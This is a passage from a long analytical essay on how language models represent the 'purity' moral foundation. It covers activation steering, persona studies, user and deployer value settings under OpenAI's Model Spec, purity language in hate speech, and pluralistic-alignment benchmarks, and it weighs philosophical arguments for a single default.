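| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Toward care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Toward the binding foundations | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegians | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | – |

The vectors mostly flattened the profile. Steering toward loyalty raised purity slightly more than it raised loyalty. The care and fairness vector lowered care by 6.1 points and raised purity by 6.9, while the vector for the binding foundations slightly lowered purity. The Qwen models did worse. Steering toward loyalty left all five of their scores within 0.13 of one another, and the other two vectors lowered Qwen3-14B's scores almost to the bottom of the scale.

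A smaller overall distance doesn't guarantee a closer match on purity. Steering Gemma toward betrayal gave the best result in the table by d², an improvement of 65%, but its purity score went from 4.7 points above the Norwegians' to 6.3 points above. The distance fell because the care and fairness scores came down. Steering toward betrayal also isn't a sensible way to bring a model closer to Norwegians' moral views.

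These failures are evidence against a very crude version of the method. The researchers built each vector from one pair of sentences, and none of the pairs mentioned purity. They used the same layer in every model and chose the steering strength by testing it on NorMistral-7B, which had failed the attention check.

### Vectors from hundreds of examples

Yu and colleagues used far more material. They had GPT-5 mini expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenarios for each foundation, plus about 200 breaches of social convention for contrast, and human experts reviewed the new scenarios. All the scenarios were single sentences with the same form and similar lengths. They then used the newer MFQ-2 questionnaire to test the resulting vectors on 14 models (seven base models and their tuned counterparts).

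Models' activations vary greatly in size, so the same α can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another. Yu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the usual size of the activations:

ρ = α / (average activation size at that layer)

They tried seven values of ρ, from −0.20 to +0.20. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with ρ. Neither exception involved purity, so the purity vector worked in all 14 models. In the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, purity was more than four times as responsive to ρ as authority, and almost as responsive as fairness.

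The shifts were modest, however. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an overall slope of 1.42, so the strongest setting would change a score by about

1.42 × 0.20 = 0.28

points on a scale from 1 to 5. Tuned Mistral-7B, with a slope of 2.62, would move by about half a point. Even these figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the layer where each vector worked best using the same questionnaire results that they then reported. Stronger steering is possible but starts to damage the model. Within the tested range, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but some lost 4 or 5 points when ρ was twice as large.

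Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B much more responsive to steering, but made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. A developer can't assume that a steering strength that works on one model family will have much effect on another.

Yu and colleagues also tried a finer method using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. For each foundation, they combined the ten features closest to its vector and steered with the combination instead. This moved scores more than the original vector did in 17 of 20 cases, but at the strongest settings it also lowered tuned Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by about 3.4 percentage points.

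It seems possible to raise purity without raising the other binding foundations. In 12 of the 14 models, purity was distinct from the other foundations in the activations, while loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all of them. But Yu and colleagues scored each vector only on its own foundation, so they didn't test whether raising purity also changed loyalty and authority.

Whether a developer should raise purity alone depends on the person. Norwegians who score high on purity also tend to score high on loyalty and authority, so a model with only purity raised would represent an unusual respondent. The woman might be such a respondent, since she has said that the body is sacred but nothing about obedience or tradition.

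Yu and colleagues compared steered models only with their own defaults, so their results can't show that a model with a stronger purity vector answers like a person with stronger purity concerns.

### Purity moves most

Personas produce much larger shifts. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 short character descriptions and had each character answer the original questionnaire, with ten repetitions per question. For each question, they measured how much the average answer varied from one persona to another. If τ(q) is the standard deviation of those averages for question q, then a model's susceptibility on a foundation is

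S = average of τ(q) over the foundation's questions

Averaging their results over the 15 models gives the middle column below. The last column shows how much the Norwegian respondents varied.

| Foundation | Variation across personas | Standard deviation among Norwegians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| Fairness | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| Authority | 0.86 | 4.5 |
| Purity | 0.98 | 5.0 |

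The numbers in the two columns aren't directly comparable, since one column describes single questions and the other totals over six. But the order is the same, with purity varying most and fairness least across both personas and Norwegians. This is mildly encouraging about fidelity because it suggests that models have learned which moral concerns people differ over most, though it doesn't show that they assign the right purity score to the right person.

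Most of the descriptions contain nothing about morality. Examples include a minimalist app developer, a Real Salt Lake soccer fan and a marketing manager who appreciates puns. The models therefore had to infer a purity score from a job or a hobby, and they made bolder guesses about purity than about care or fairness.

One persona was a traditionalist who firmly believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December. Across all the models, this persona averaged 4.40 out of 5 on purity, compared with 1.95 when the models had no persona. A skeptical statistician who worries about people misreading "dimensionality reduction techniques" scored 1.02. Costa and colleagues had no human answers to compare these scores with, so the 4.40 could be a good estimate of how much people who are strict about Christmas care about chastity and disgust, or it could be a stereotype.

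The scores without personas put the Qwen results in context. On this scale, politically moderate Americans average 2.10 for purity and the Norwegians 2.33. The models' scores range from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, well below both groups, to 3.52 for GPT-4.1 Nano, well above both.

A steered model should also give the same person the same answer when a question is repeated. Costa and colleagues measured this as robustness, the inverse of the average variation when a persona answers the same question repeatedly. The Claude models were about 30 times as robust as those from DeepSeek, xAI and Meta. In 11 of the 15 models, answers were less consistent on purity than on any other foundation. (Oliver and colleagues found high consistency on purity, but they used vignettes without personas and measured consistency differently.) With DeepSeek V3, a persona's rating of a purity question typically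 varied by about 0.45 points between tries, even at a setting that keeps randomness low. Some random variation therefore remains after steering, at least in the less consistent models.

### Models playing conservatives

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was an early test of whether language models adapt their moral reasoning to a stated identity. Simmons gave models everyday moral scenarios, told them to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and asked for a verdict and an argument. The arguments drew more heavily on the moral foundations associated with the stated identity. This showed that models could sound like liberals and conservatives, but left open whether they matched real ones.

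Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, made that comparison. They gave moral statements to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna, and compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a study published in 2009. The models answered in three ways:

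- with no identity
- as "someone with" liberal or conservative political views
- as one of 28 detailed characters based on survey data, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who runs a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa

The models came within 0.03 points of real liberals on purity, on a scale from 1 to 6, when told only to answer as liberals. Their scores moved 1.67 points from the default to get there, so a large shift can be accurate. They scored about 0.49 points above real conservatives when told to answer as conservatives. With the conservative characters, the excess grew to 1.38 points, or 2.3 standard deviations. Authority was the only foundation with a larger error.

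Their figures also show how far apart the two political groups would be if the models were right. (The paper prints its plus and minus signs inconsistently, but the sizes of the differences fit together.)

| Respondents | Conservatives' purity score minus liberals' |
| --- | --- |
| Real people | 1.04 |
| Models told only the ideology | 1.50 |
| Models playing detailed characters | 2.57 |

The models exaggerated the real difference between the two groups by nearly half when told only the ideology, and more than doubled it when playing characters. The difference between the models' scores for the two groups is more trustworthy than the individual scores, because a general tendency to agree would raise both and mostly cancel out in the subtraction. The models tended to agree with statements about every foundation, and by default they scored higher on purity than real conservatives did.

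A fairer test would compare the characters with real people of the same age, religion and background. An older rural Protestant may well care more about purity than the average conservative, so part of the 1.38-point excess might then disappear. The human answers also came from volunteers more than 15 years ago, and much newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Even so, Smith-Vaniz and colleagues knew of no human group that scored as high on purity and authority as these characters did, and they attribute the pattern to stereotyping.

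If that is right, giving a model more information about someone can make it less accurate. A user who mentions her church and her small town might get more extreme answers about purity than one who states only her view. People often volunteer such details, and anyone trying to persuade them could collect the same ones.

### A faithful answer and a caricature

Once the woman has told a model that she regards the body as sacred, a faithful answer to her question might be:

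"If your mother's body is still sacred, composting is hard to accept because it treats her remains as material to turn into something else. That is a serious reason to refuse, even though composting harms nobody. Some people who share your belief think returning to the earth can be reverent, so it may help to work out whether you object to the process itself or to how it would be done."

A caricature might be:

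"Composting your mother would be a disgusting abomination. It defies God and tradition, and no decent son would throw her out like kitchen scraps."

Both answers treat composting as wrong on her view, and neither dismisses her concern because no one is harmed. But she never mentioned God or tradition, and the second answer infers a religious personality from one belief. It also replaces reverence with disgust and turns her unease about a decision into contempt for her brother. The model behind the second answer would probably score higher on purity in a questionnaire, so a developer who optimized for movement in that score would end up with a model that caricatures views like hers.

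The faithful answer is invented too, and it could be wrong about what people with this belief think. To find out, researchers would need to recruit people who say that the body is sacred after death, rather than using conservatives or churchgoers as a proxy. They would then ask these people about composting and record

- whether they think it is wrong, and how wrong
- their reasons, in their own words
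- their views on God, authority and tradition
- how well each of the two answers represents their view

The verdicts would show whether the model is too certain. Suppose 140 of 200 such people call composting wrong, which is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A model that always presents composting as forbidden on this view would clearly overstate their agreement. The reasons would show whether disgust or reverence is more typical, and the other views would show how much the model can safely infer from the one belief she stated.

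The ratings would test the written answers directly, but they shouldn't be the only measure. People sometimes like a more forceful version of their own opinion, so a caricature might get good ratings from the people whose views it exaggerates. Comparing the answer with the reasons those people gave beforehand would reveal the exaggeration.

Group data can't show whether a model represents a particular person's views. To test that, researchers could ask each participant for 20 purity judgments, give the model ten of them, and have it predict the other ten. The model would have learned something about the individual only if its predictions were more accurate than the average answers of people who share that participant's belief.

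The Norwegian study and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues both used human answers, but only to questionnaires, and neither examined the advice a steered model writes. Until someone does, a model can avoid the worst caricatures by keeping to what the user has said and asking about the rest. It can begin answering the woman's question from her belief about her mother's body, without knowing her church attendance, politics or hometown.

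## Value settings for users and deployers

Under OpenAI's published rules, a model may answer from a particular moral view only if someone explicitly asks it to, not just because the user seems to hold that view. People with purity concerns who never write a value setting therefore get the default answers, and some who mention their beliefs may get them too.

### Forms a setting can take

A value setting is a control or stored instruction that changes a model's moral profile. Users write some settings, and deployers (organizations that build products on a model) write others. For the question about composting, the main forms might look like this:

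| Form | Who writes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom instruction | The user | "When I ask about burial, answer from my belief that the body stays sacred" |
| Stored profile | The product, from what the user has told it | "Regards the body as sacred after death" |
| System prompt | The deployer | A burial society tells its chatbot to follow the society's teaching on the dead |
| Inferred profile | The model, from past conversations | "Probably religious, likely to object to composting" |

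The ready-made controls that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT adjust the model's manner rather than its values. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users in January 2026 could choose a base style and tone and tune characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. A warmer model might tell the woman more gently that composting harms nobody, but she would have to put her belief into words to change that judgment.

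Where she states her belief also matters. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition notes that ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not realize this (OpenAI, 2025). A belief she mentioned at the start could be cut before she asks her question. A saved instruction should avoid the problem.

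Users know least about a deployer's system prompt, which they may never see. When it conflicts with their requests, OpenAI's models are supposed to follow the deployer. On a composting company's chatbot, the woman might hear only reasons in favor of composting, and she couldn't tell whether this came from the model's default or the company's instructions. OpenAI gives deployers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. Few grieving families will compare chatbots, so that seems a weak safeguard here.

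### Declared and inferred profiles

A declared profile contains only what the user chooses to state. It is likely to be accurate on the points it covers, and the user has agreed to its use. But it takes effort to write, and few people could list in advance every purity question they care about. An inferred profile requires no effort from the user and can cover more questions, but the user may not know it exists.

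Inferring a user's values is especially risky for purity. The persona studies showed that models make bold guesses about purity from little evidence, and that more detail about a person can make them exaggerate more. People also ask questions on behalf of others, so a hospital nurse who often looks up Jewish and Muslim burial customs for patients' families could end up with a profile that describes her as devout.

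Even perfect knowledge of someone's religion would leave many errors. In the invented population where a quarter of people are devout, 62% of devout people and 6% of everyone else call composting wrong. A model that assumed all devout people object and nobody else does would be wrong about

0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

or 14% of people. A model that assumed nobody objects would be wrong about 20%, so the inference does improve accuracy. However, it would also attribute a purity view to the 9.5% of people who are devout but don't object. If the profile is hidden, they can't correct it.

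A model can avoid much of this by asking the user whether its guess is right. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec edition of October 29, 2026. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. The woman's model could similarly ask, "You've told me you regard the body as sacred. Should I answer on that basis?" A simple yes would turn the inferred profile into a declared one.

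A user who agrees to one use of a profile hasn't agreed to every use. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example from the same edition. A user who has privately mentioned her pregnancy asks for an email to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the email should refer only to dietary restrictions. By the same reasoning, if the woman in the earlier example asked for a note to her brother about the funeral, the model shouldn't mention her beliefs about the body unless she wanted it to.

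### What OpenAI's Model Spec allows

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. (OpenAI calls deployers "developers".)

| Level | Who can change the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | Deployers too |
| User | Deployers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Deployers and users, explicitly or through context |

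The table follows the 2025 edition, but the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Quoted text has no authority by default. If the woman pasted an email from her brother that said "Stop treating the body as sacred", the model should treat it as his opinion and keep following her setting.

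A model's treatment of contested questions is a default that people can change only deliberately. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) that tone and style are guidelines, which can shift with context, while truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI requires the explicit instruction so that the change stays visible. Infobae reports that the October edition of the Model Spec keeps this rule for perspectives. Users and deployers can request a perspective, but models shouldn't infer one from guesses about what someone wants to hear.

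Stating a belief may not count as asking for an answer based on it. According to Clubic, users who call themselves committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. If the same rule applies to composting, the woman who says "I believe the body is sacred" would get a balanced answer unless she added "so answer from that belief". In the job-offer example, by contrast, the model can use a stated priority without a special request.

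Her question resembles both examples. She is making a decision for her own family, as with a job offer, but she is also asking whether something is wrong, which people dispute. It is probably sensible for the model to treat her belief as a priority in the decision, as long as it says so and doesn't present the belief as the settled answer for everyone. A model that ignored her belief for the sake of balance would give her much the same reply it would give a stranger.

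OpenAI also wants its models not to moralize when nobody has asked for a moral judgment. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. By the same logic, if the brother asked how to arrange composting, the model should explain the procedure without warning him about desecration. A higher default weight on purity would therefore mainly affect answers to people who ask for a judgment or advice.

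OpenAI restricts its own use of settings too. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, customization, personalization and localization must never override a principle above guideline level, except for localization required by law. OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in these products. So it couldn't give ChatGPT a stricter purity profile in a devout country if that meant presenting one side of a contested question as correct. It encourages deployers to follow these principles but doesn't require them to, so a religious organization could build a product with such a profile.

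These documents are evidence of what OpenAI intends, but its models may behave differently. The company said in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a written document, called a constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. With a rule about explicit requests, users know what to type, but the rule can give a bad result in cases its writers didn't foresee, such as a question that is both personal and contested. A model that relies more on judgment may handle such a question better, but users will find it harder to predict which value settings it will follow.

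### Where purity settings should stop

Some limits on purity settings are easy to justify. A user who keeps kosher should be able to rule out pork recipes, and a user in mourning should be able to have the model plan around the customs she observes, since neither setting demeans anyone. But a developer has good reason to refuse a setting that demeans an ethnic group by telling the model to describe it as filthy, even if the user sincerely believes the description. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer toward many attributes "within an acceptable range", but they concede the choice of attributes can be subjective or arbitrary.

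Research on hate speech shows why the second kind of setting is a serious concern. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, of which 1,453 were hate speech. Native speakers labeled each tweet with up to three moral categories and highlighted the words that justified each label. The hateful tweets rarely lacked moral content, and they relied most on harm, betrayal and "degradation", the label for purity violations. Degradation was more prominent in Italian and English than in Persian and Portuguese. One English tweet labeled as hateful calls liberals mentally ill, which the annotator marked as degradation.

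The woman's objection uses some of the same vocabulary, since she says that composting would degrade her mother. A filter that blocked any setting about defilement or degradation would block hers. Material like this could also teach a filter a lopsided view of purity, because the corpus contains 5,513 words under degradation and only 970 under purity. A model trained on it would see far more contempt than reverence. (Trager and colleagues drew most of the tweets from collections about hate speech, offensive language and politics, so the figures don't show how much purity language in general is hateful.)

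The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini could make these distinctions. They scored the models with F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged items that belong in a category with the share of true cases the model finds.

| Task | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify hate speech | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Identify the moral category | 0.18 | 0.44 |

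The scores in the second row are low even though a model got credit for matching any of the annotators' labels. These models were much better at recognizing hate than at identifying the moral concern involved. This favors basing a limit on whether a setting attacks people rather than on whether it involves purity. But even the first task produced many errors. With 70% precision and recall, a filter would miss three in ten hateful settings, and three in ten of the settings it blocked would not be hateful. Newer models may well do better, and written settings may be easier or harder to classify than tweets.

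A workable limit would depend on what the setting judges:

| What the setting judges | Example | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own conduct | "I don't eat pork" | Follow it |
| A shared family decision | "Treat my mother's body as sacred" | Follow it, and acknowledge that relatives may disagree |
| Other people's conduct | "Answer questions about sex from my church's teaching" | Follow it, and attribute the view to the church |
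| People themselves | "Describe this ethnic group as unclean" | Refuse |

The third row is the hardest because a teaching about an act can easily become contempt for the people who do it. A model can follow a setting that asks for statements like "My church teaches that sex outside marriage is wrong," which describes a view about conduct, and still decline to write "People who have sex outside marriage are dirty," which uses the same teaching to degrade people. But users will also write settings that fall between the two.

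The topic of a purity rule can't by itself settle whether a model should help with it. A food rule that excludes meals cooked by members of a lower caste treats those people as a source of pollution, even though it may look like ordinary dietary law. Mourning customs can raise the same problem when they restrict who may touch the body. A model could help someone follow a restriction on her own conduct and still refuse to help her impose it on others. The stakes are higher for deployers. OpenAI's red lines prohibit persecution and the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", so a landlord who used a purity setting to screen out tenants from a supposedly polluting caste would presumably violate them.

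A setting should also apply only where the user meant it to. Clubic describes a user who asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he wants a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then place the order if he confirms, but it shouldn't ask at all when he orders cupcakes for his child's class. A user who keeps kosher might likewise order lunch for colleagues who don't, and the model has no reason to object.

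### Why the default still matters

A setting helps only the people who use it, and it is unclear how many do. OpenAI's release notes describe the personalization menu but don't give the number of people who have changed anything in it. If 10% of users wrote a value setting, and people with purity concerns were no more likely than others to write one, 180 out of every 200 people who object to composting would still get the default. Even if half of them wrote one, 100 would still get it. People who use ChatGPT without logging in presumably have no stored profile.

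The rule against inferring perspectives makes the default matter more. It protects people from wrong guesses but also stops the model from adjusting its answer for someone who doesn't ask. The woman may not know that she can ask for an answer from the perspective of her belief. If the default reply treats harm as the only question, she may not realize that another kind of answer was available.

People who write value settings still depend on the default for anything their instructions don't cover, so someone who writes an instruction about burial still gets the default on organ donation and chastity. The effect of a setting can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time at two settings and unintentionally shortened it at a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4. A similar mistake in a value setting could be harder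 to notice, because a user who got a slightly more lenient answer about purity would have nothing to compare it with.

Developers therefore still have to choose a good default and decide whose views should shape it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. But broad agreement on rules such as objectivity doesn't show that people with purity concerns find the resulting answers fair. To learn that, OpenAI would need to show them default answers to questions like the one about composting and report their ratings separately.

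## One default profile compared with the three kinds of pluralism

Researchers have tested all three kinds of pluralism against ordinary models on shared benchmarks. The best recent method covers noticeably more values than a model's default, but just telling the model to include diverse views achieves nearly half of that gain. None of the results measure purity separately. Whether pluralism or one default serves purity concerns better therefore depends largely on moral and political arguments, and the case for one default is stronger than it first appears.

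### Community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) was an early attempt to build all three kinds into one system. A large main model works with six smaller community models, which the researchers trained further on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question. What the main model does with the comments depends on the kind of pluralism:

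- Overton: it combines all six comments into one reply
- steerable: it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and answers from that
- distributional: it works out a separate set of answer probabilities for each comment, then averages them

The average is

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the set of probabilities given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. This design has an advantage for purity, because an auditor could look at the devout community's answers separately instead of seeing only the national total. But it works only if each community model really represents its community, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test.

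Here is how the system did with ChatGPT as the main model:

| Test | Plain ChatGPT | Told to reflect diverse views | Modular Pluralism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering to a stated value (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Steering to a demographic group (accuracy) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from national survey answers (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like total variation distance, is 0 for a perfect match. Modular Pluralism's replies also covered more of the relevant values, by up to 50.3% over the strongest alternative.

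Religion is the closest these tests come to purity. Of the eight demographic attributes, it showed the smallest gain over plain ChatGPT, 1.3 percentage points compared with 8.3 for political party. That is unsurprising, since the community models learned from political news and Reddit, and none represents a religious community. A developer could add one that does. Adding a model of African or Asian culture reduced the distance from survey answers in countries there by 5% to 7%. Even so, only about half of the community models' comments appeared in the final replies, so a comment about desecration might well be left out.

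### The VITAL benchmark and later systems

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions, with much worse results. The researchers filtered existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas for health topics and got 1,649 situations for coverage, 15,340 items for steering and 1,857 for matching a population. A few come close to purity, such as a question about whether engineering animals to grow organs for people is an appropriate use of technology or takes it too far.

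A prompt asking for diverse views covered more values than Modular Pluralism with all eight tuned models, and the plain model covered more with seven. Plain models and prompting also did best at steering. Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching populations, where it sometimes came first.

The coverage scores exaggerate Modular Pluralism's failure, though, because the automated test checks a reply sentence by sentence and so favors longer replies. With ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism covered 18% of the values in about five sentences, while prompting covered 32% in nearly twelve, so Modular Pluralism covered slightly more per sentence.

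Two later systems replaced the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used a model to invent six personas for each question, each with its own core value, ethical framework and role in the situation. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) started from a list of 31 values. A classifier picks the six most relevant to the question, the system steers a small model's activations toward each value in turn to produce a comment, and a main model uses the comments to answer. The table averages the published coverage scores for the seven tuned models that appear in all three health papers.

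| Method | Average coverage of values on VITAL |
| --- | --- |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.3% |
| Plain model | 26.9% |
| Invented personas | 29.9% |
| Prompt asking for diverse views | 31.4% |
| VISPA | 36.4% |

VISPA beats prompting on all seven models, by 2 to 13 points, though Zheng and colleagues left the prompting results out of their own comparison. Some of this gain could again be due to length. VISPA also takes far more work than adding a sentence to the prompt, and it still misses nearly two-thirds of the values. Fu and colleagues instead trained a single small model to cover more views. On their own test, it scored 19.1% higher than a modular system, in relative terms.

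The steering results don't clearly rank the methods, because the papers disagree. With ChatGPT, the persona method scores 64.8% in Zhong and colleagues' paper, but 48.0% and 49.9% on the two steering tasks in Zheng and colleagues' paper. VISPA, also with ChatGPT, scores 68.7% and 53.3% on those two tasks. Most of the models in these studies are also old. When Zheng and colleagues tried the newer Gemma 3 12B, the plain model already scored 72.5% on one steering task, which left less room for any method to improve.

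### Why the benchmarks can't settle the question for purity

The main results in these papers don't separate purity from other values. VISPA's list of values includes tradition, honor, karma and spirituality, but not purity. Its classifier put spirituality among the six most relevant values for only 2.5% of the situations in the coverage test, compared with 66.4% for harmfulness. If VISPA treated the composting question the same way, its answer would probably discuss harm and might not mention the sacred, even though the system was designed for pluralism.

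The benchmarks also score sets of answers, while a user sees one answer at a time. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a system can do well on sets of answers and badly on individual ones, and proposes evaluating how a model's next reply changes after a user expresses a view. By that standard, a single default could serve the woman asking about composting fairly well. Its first answer might be "It harms nobody," but if she replied that composting would still degrade her mother, a good second answer would address that objection.

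### The case for one default

A single default would give the woman and her brother the same answer, however each of them described the situation. That is valuable in a family dispute, where steered models could give each of them a well-written case for what they already believed. A single default also can't give someone a caricature of their religion, because it doesn't adapt to religion.

A single default is also much easier to audit. Asking 200 moral questions 100 times each takes 20,000 queries for one default and a million for a model with 50 moral profiles. A developer can also publish the principles behind the default. Constitutional AI trains a model on a written list of principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of the workers who rate a model's answers.

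These advantages depend on the default being stable, but small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's moral judgments. Developers can work on making the default more stable without adopting pluralism.

A defender of the single default could go further and deny that its low weight on purity is a flaw. A gap between a model and the average American doesn't show which of them is right. The two main arguments for this position are that purity concerns are really concerns about harm and that disgust is an unreliable guide to right and wrong.

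### Purity as perceived harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that all moral judgments follow one template, in which someone harms a vulnerable victim. They count anything the person judging perceives as harm, which can include damage to a soul, a family or a dead parent. In experiments they published with Adrian Ward in 2014, people were more likely to see victims in supposedly victimless acts when they had to answer quickly. This suggests that they weren't just inventing victims afterward to justify their judgments.

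Gray and Jonathan Keeney have also argued that the purity scenarios in psychologists' tests are stranger and less severe than the harm scenarios. If so, models may judge purity violations leniently partly because the scenarios are strange. Kirgis's finding that most models were lenient about odd breaches of convention is consistent with this.

Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham reply that a definition of harm broad enough to include damage to the soul explains little. Haidt's interviews used stories written to rule out harm, such as one about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Many people admitted they couldn't identify any harm but still called it wrong. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants didn't believe the story was harmless, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence comes from Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, who found that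 innocent intentions excuse harmful acts more than they excuse incest or eating taboo food. If purity were just another kind of harm, it is unclear why intentions would matter less for purity violations.

The dispute is still open, but Gray and Schein's theory supports the default less than it seems to. If they are right, the woman who says that composting degrades her mother perceives her mother as a victim, so a model that tells her "it harms nobody" contradicts the perception her judgment rests on. Their theory would make a separate weight for purity unnecessary only if models used "harm" as broadly as people do, and the models' answers suggest that they don't.

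A model can also help her without settling the theory first. It could ask, "Would this still feel wrong if you were certain it couldn't hurt her in any way?" If she says yes, an answer about harm won't address her concern.

### Disgust as a moral guide

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a more direct defense of giving purity little weight. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that disgust reflects a wish to distance ourselves from our animal nature and decay. Disgust often follows magical ideas of contamination, as when people refuse a drink that has touched a sterilized cockroach. Societies also project it onto people they want to subordinate, and have described Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes as slimy, smelly or unclean. Indignation about harm can also be mistaken, but people can examine and debate a claim of harm much more easily than a claim that something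 is disgusting.

On this view, a developer who gave disgust more weight because the public does would be copying a bias. The history of how people have used disgust makes this a serious argument, particularly about purity judgments that condemn groups. It applies less well to the woman, because Nussbaum is mainly concerned with disgust as a basis for law and the woman isn't asking for a ban on composting. Her objection may also come from reverence rather than disgust.

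Leon Kass, who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, defended disgust in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. He argued that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that we can't fully put into words. His examples include incest between consenting adults and mutilating a corpse. He thought few people could give a complete argument against either, but that we would be foolish to conclude that nothing is wrong with them.

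Kass admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. His view's main weakness is that it gives no reliable way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. Many people were once just as confident in their repugnance at interracial marriage. His examples therefore support treating repugnance as a reason to look more closely rather than as a verdict. A model would overlook what Kass gets right if it dismissed the woman's reaction because she couldn't defend it, but it would ignore the danger Nussbaum describes if it took her reaction as proof that composting is wrong.

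### Fair treatment of people who disagree

Another argument for including purity doesn't depend on whether purity judgments are correct. The philosopher John Rawls held that free and reasonable people will always disagree about religion and how to live, so a government should justify its basic laws in terms that all of them can accept. By analogy, a widely used model that answers every question about the dead from one contested view is unfair to people who hold other views. The brother and his sister get the same words, but the answer addresses only the brother's reasons.

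There are two good objections to this analogy. The first is that a company isn't a government, and the woman can close the app. The second is that Rawls's approach would keep purity out of the justification for many laws, since people who don't share the underlying beliefs can't be expected to accept that justification. So a defender of the default could say that a harm-based morality is the fair common ground.

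The second objection works for some questions but not for hers. If a user asks whether the state should ban composting, a model has good reason to give more weight to considerations that citizens can share. But Rawls never asked people to leave their religion out of their private decisions, and the woman is making one about her own mother. Using the same public standard for both questions would be a mistake. (Nussbaum, too, defends a form of liberalism that respects people's differing religious and moral views, so someone could distrust disgust as a basis for law and still want the model to take the woman's belief seriously.)

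### A default revised by public input

A developer could keep a single default and let the public help to write it. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), the researchers

1. asked members of the public to propose and vote on guidelines for an AI system's behavior
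2. selected guidelines based on the votes
3. grouped and rewrote them into principles, which became a constitution
4. trained a model on the constitution and evaluated it

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. OpenAI also used its *Collective alignment* survey to revise the Model Spec, but decided on the changes itself.

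Majority rule is a problem for minority concerns. In the invented population, only 20% of people would support the principle "Treat composting a body as wrong," so it would fail. Even if every devout person backed it, they make up only a quarter of the population, so it would also need the support of

(0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33

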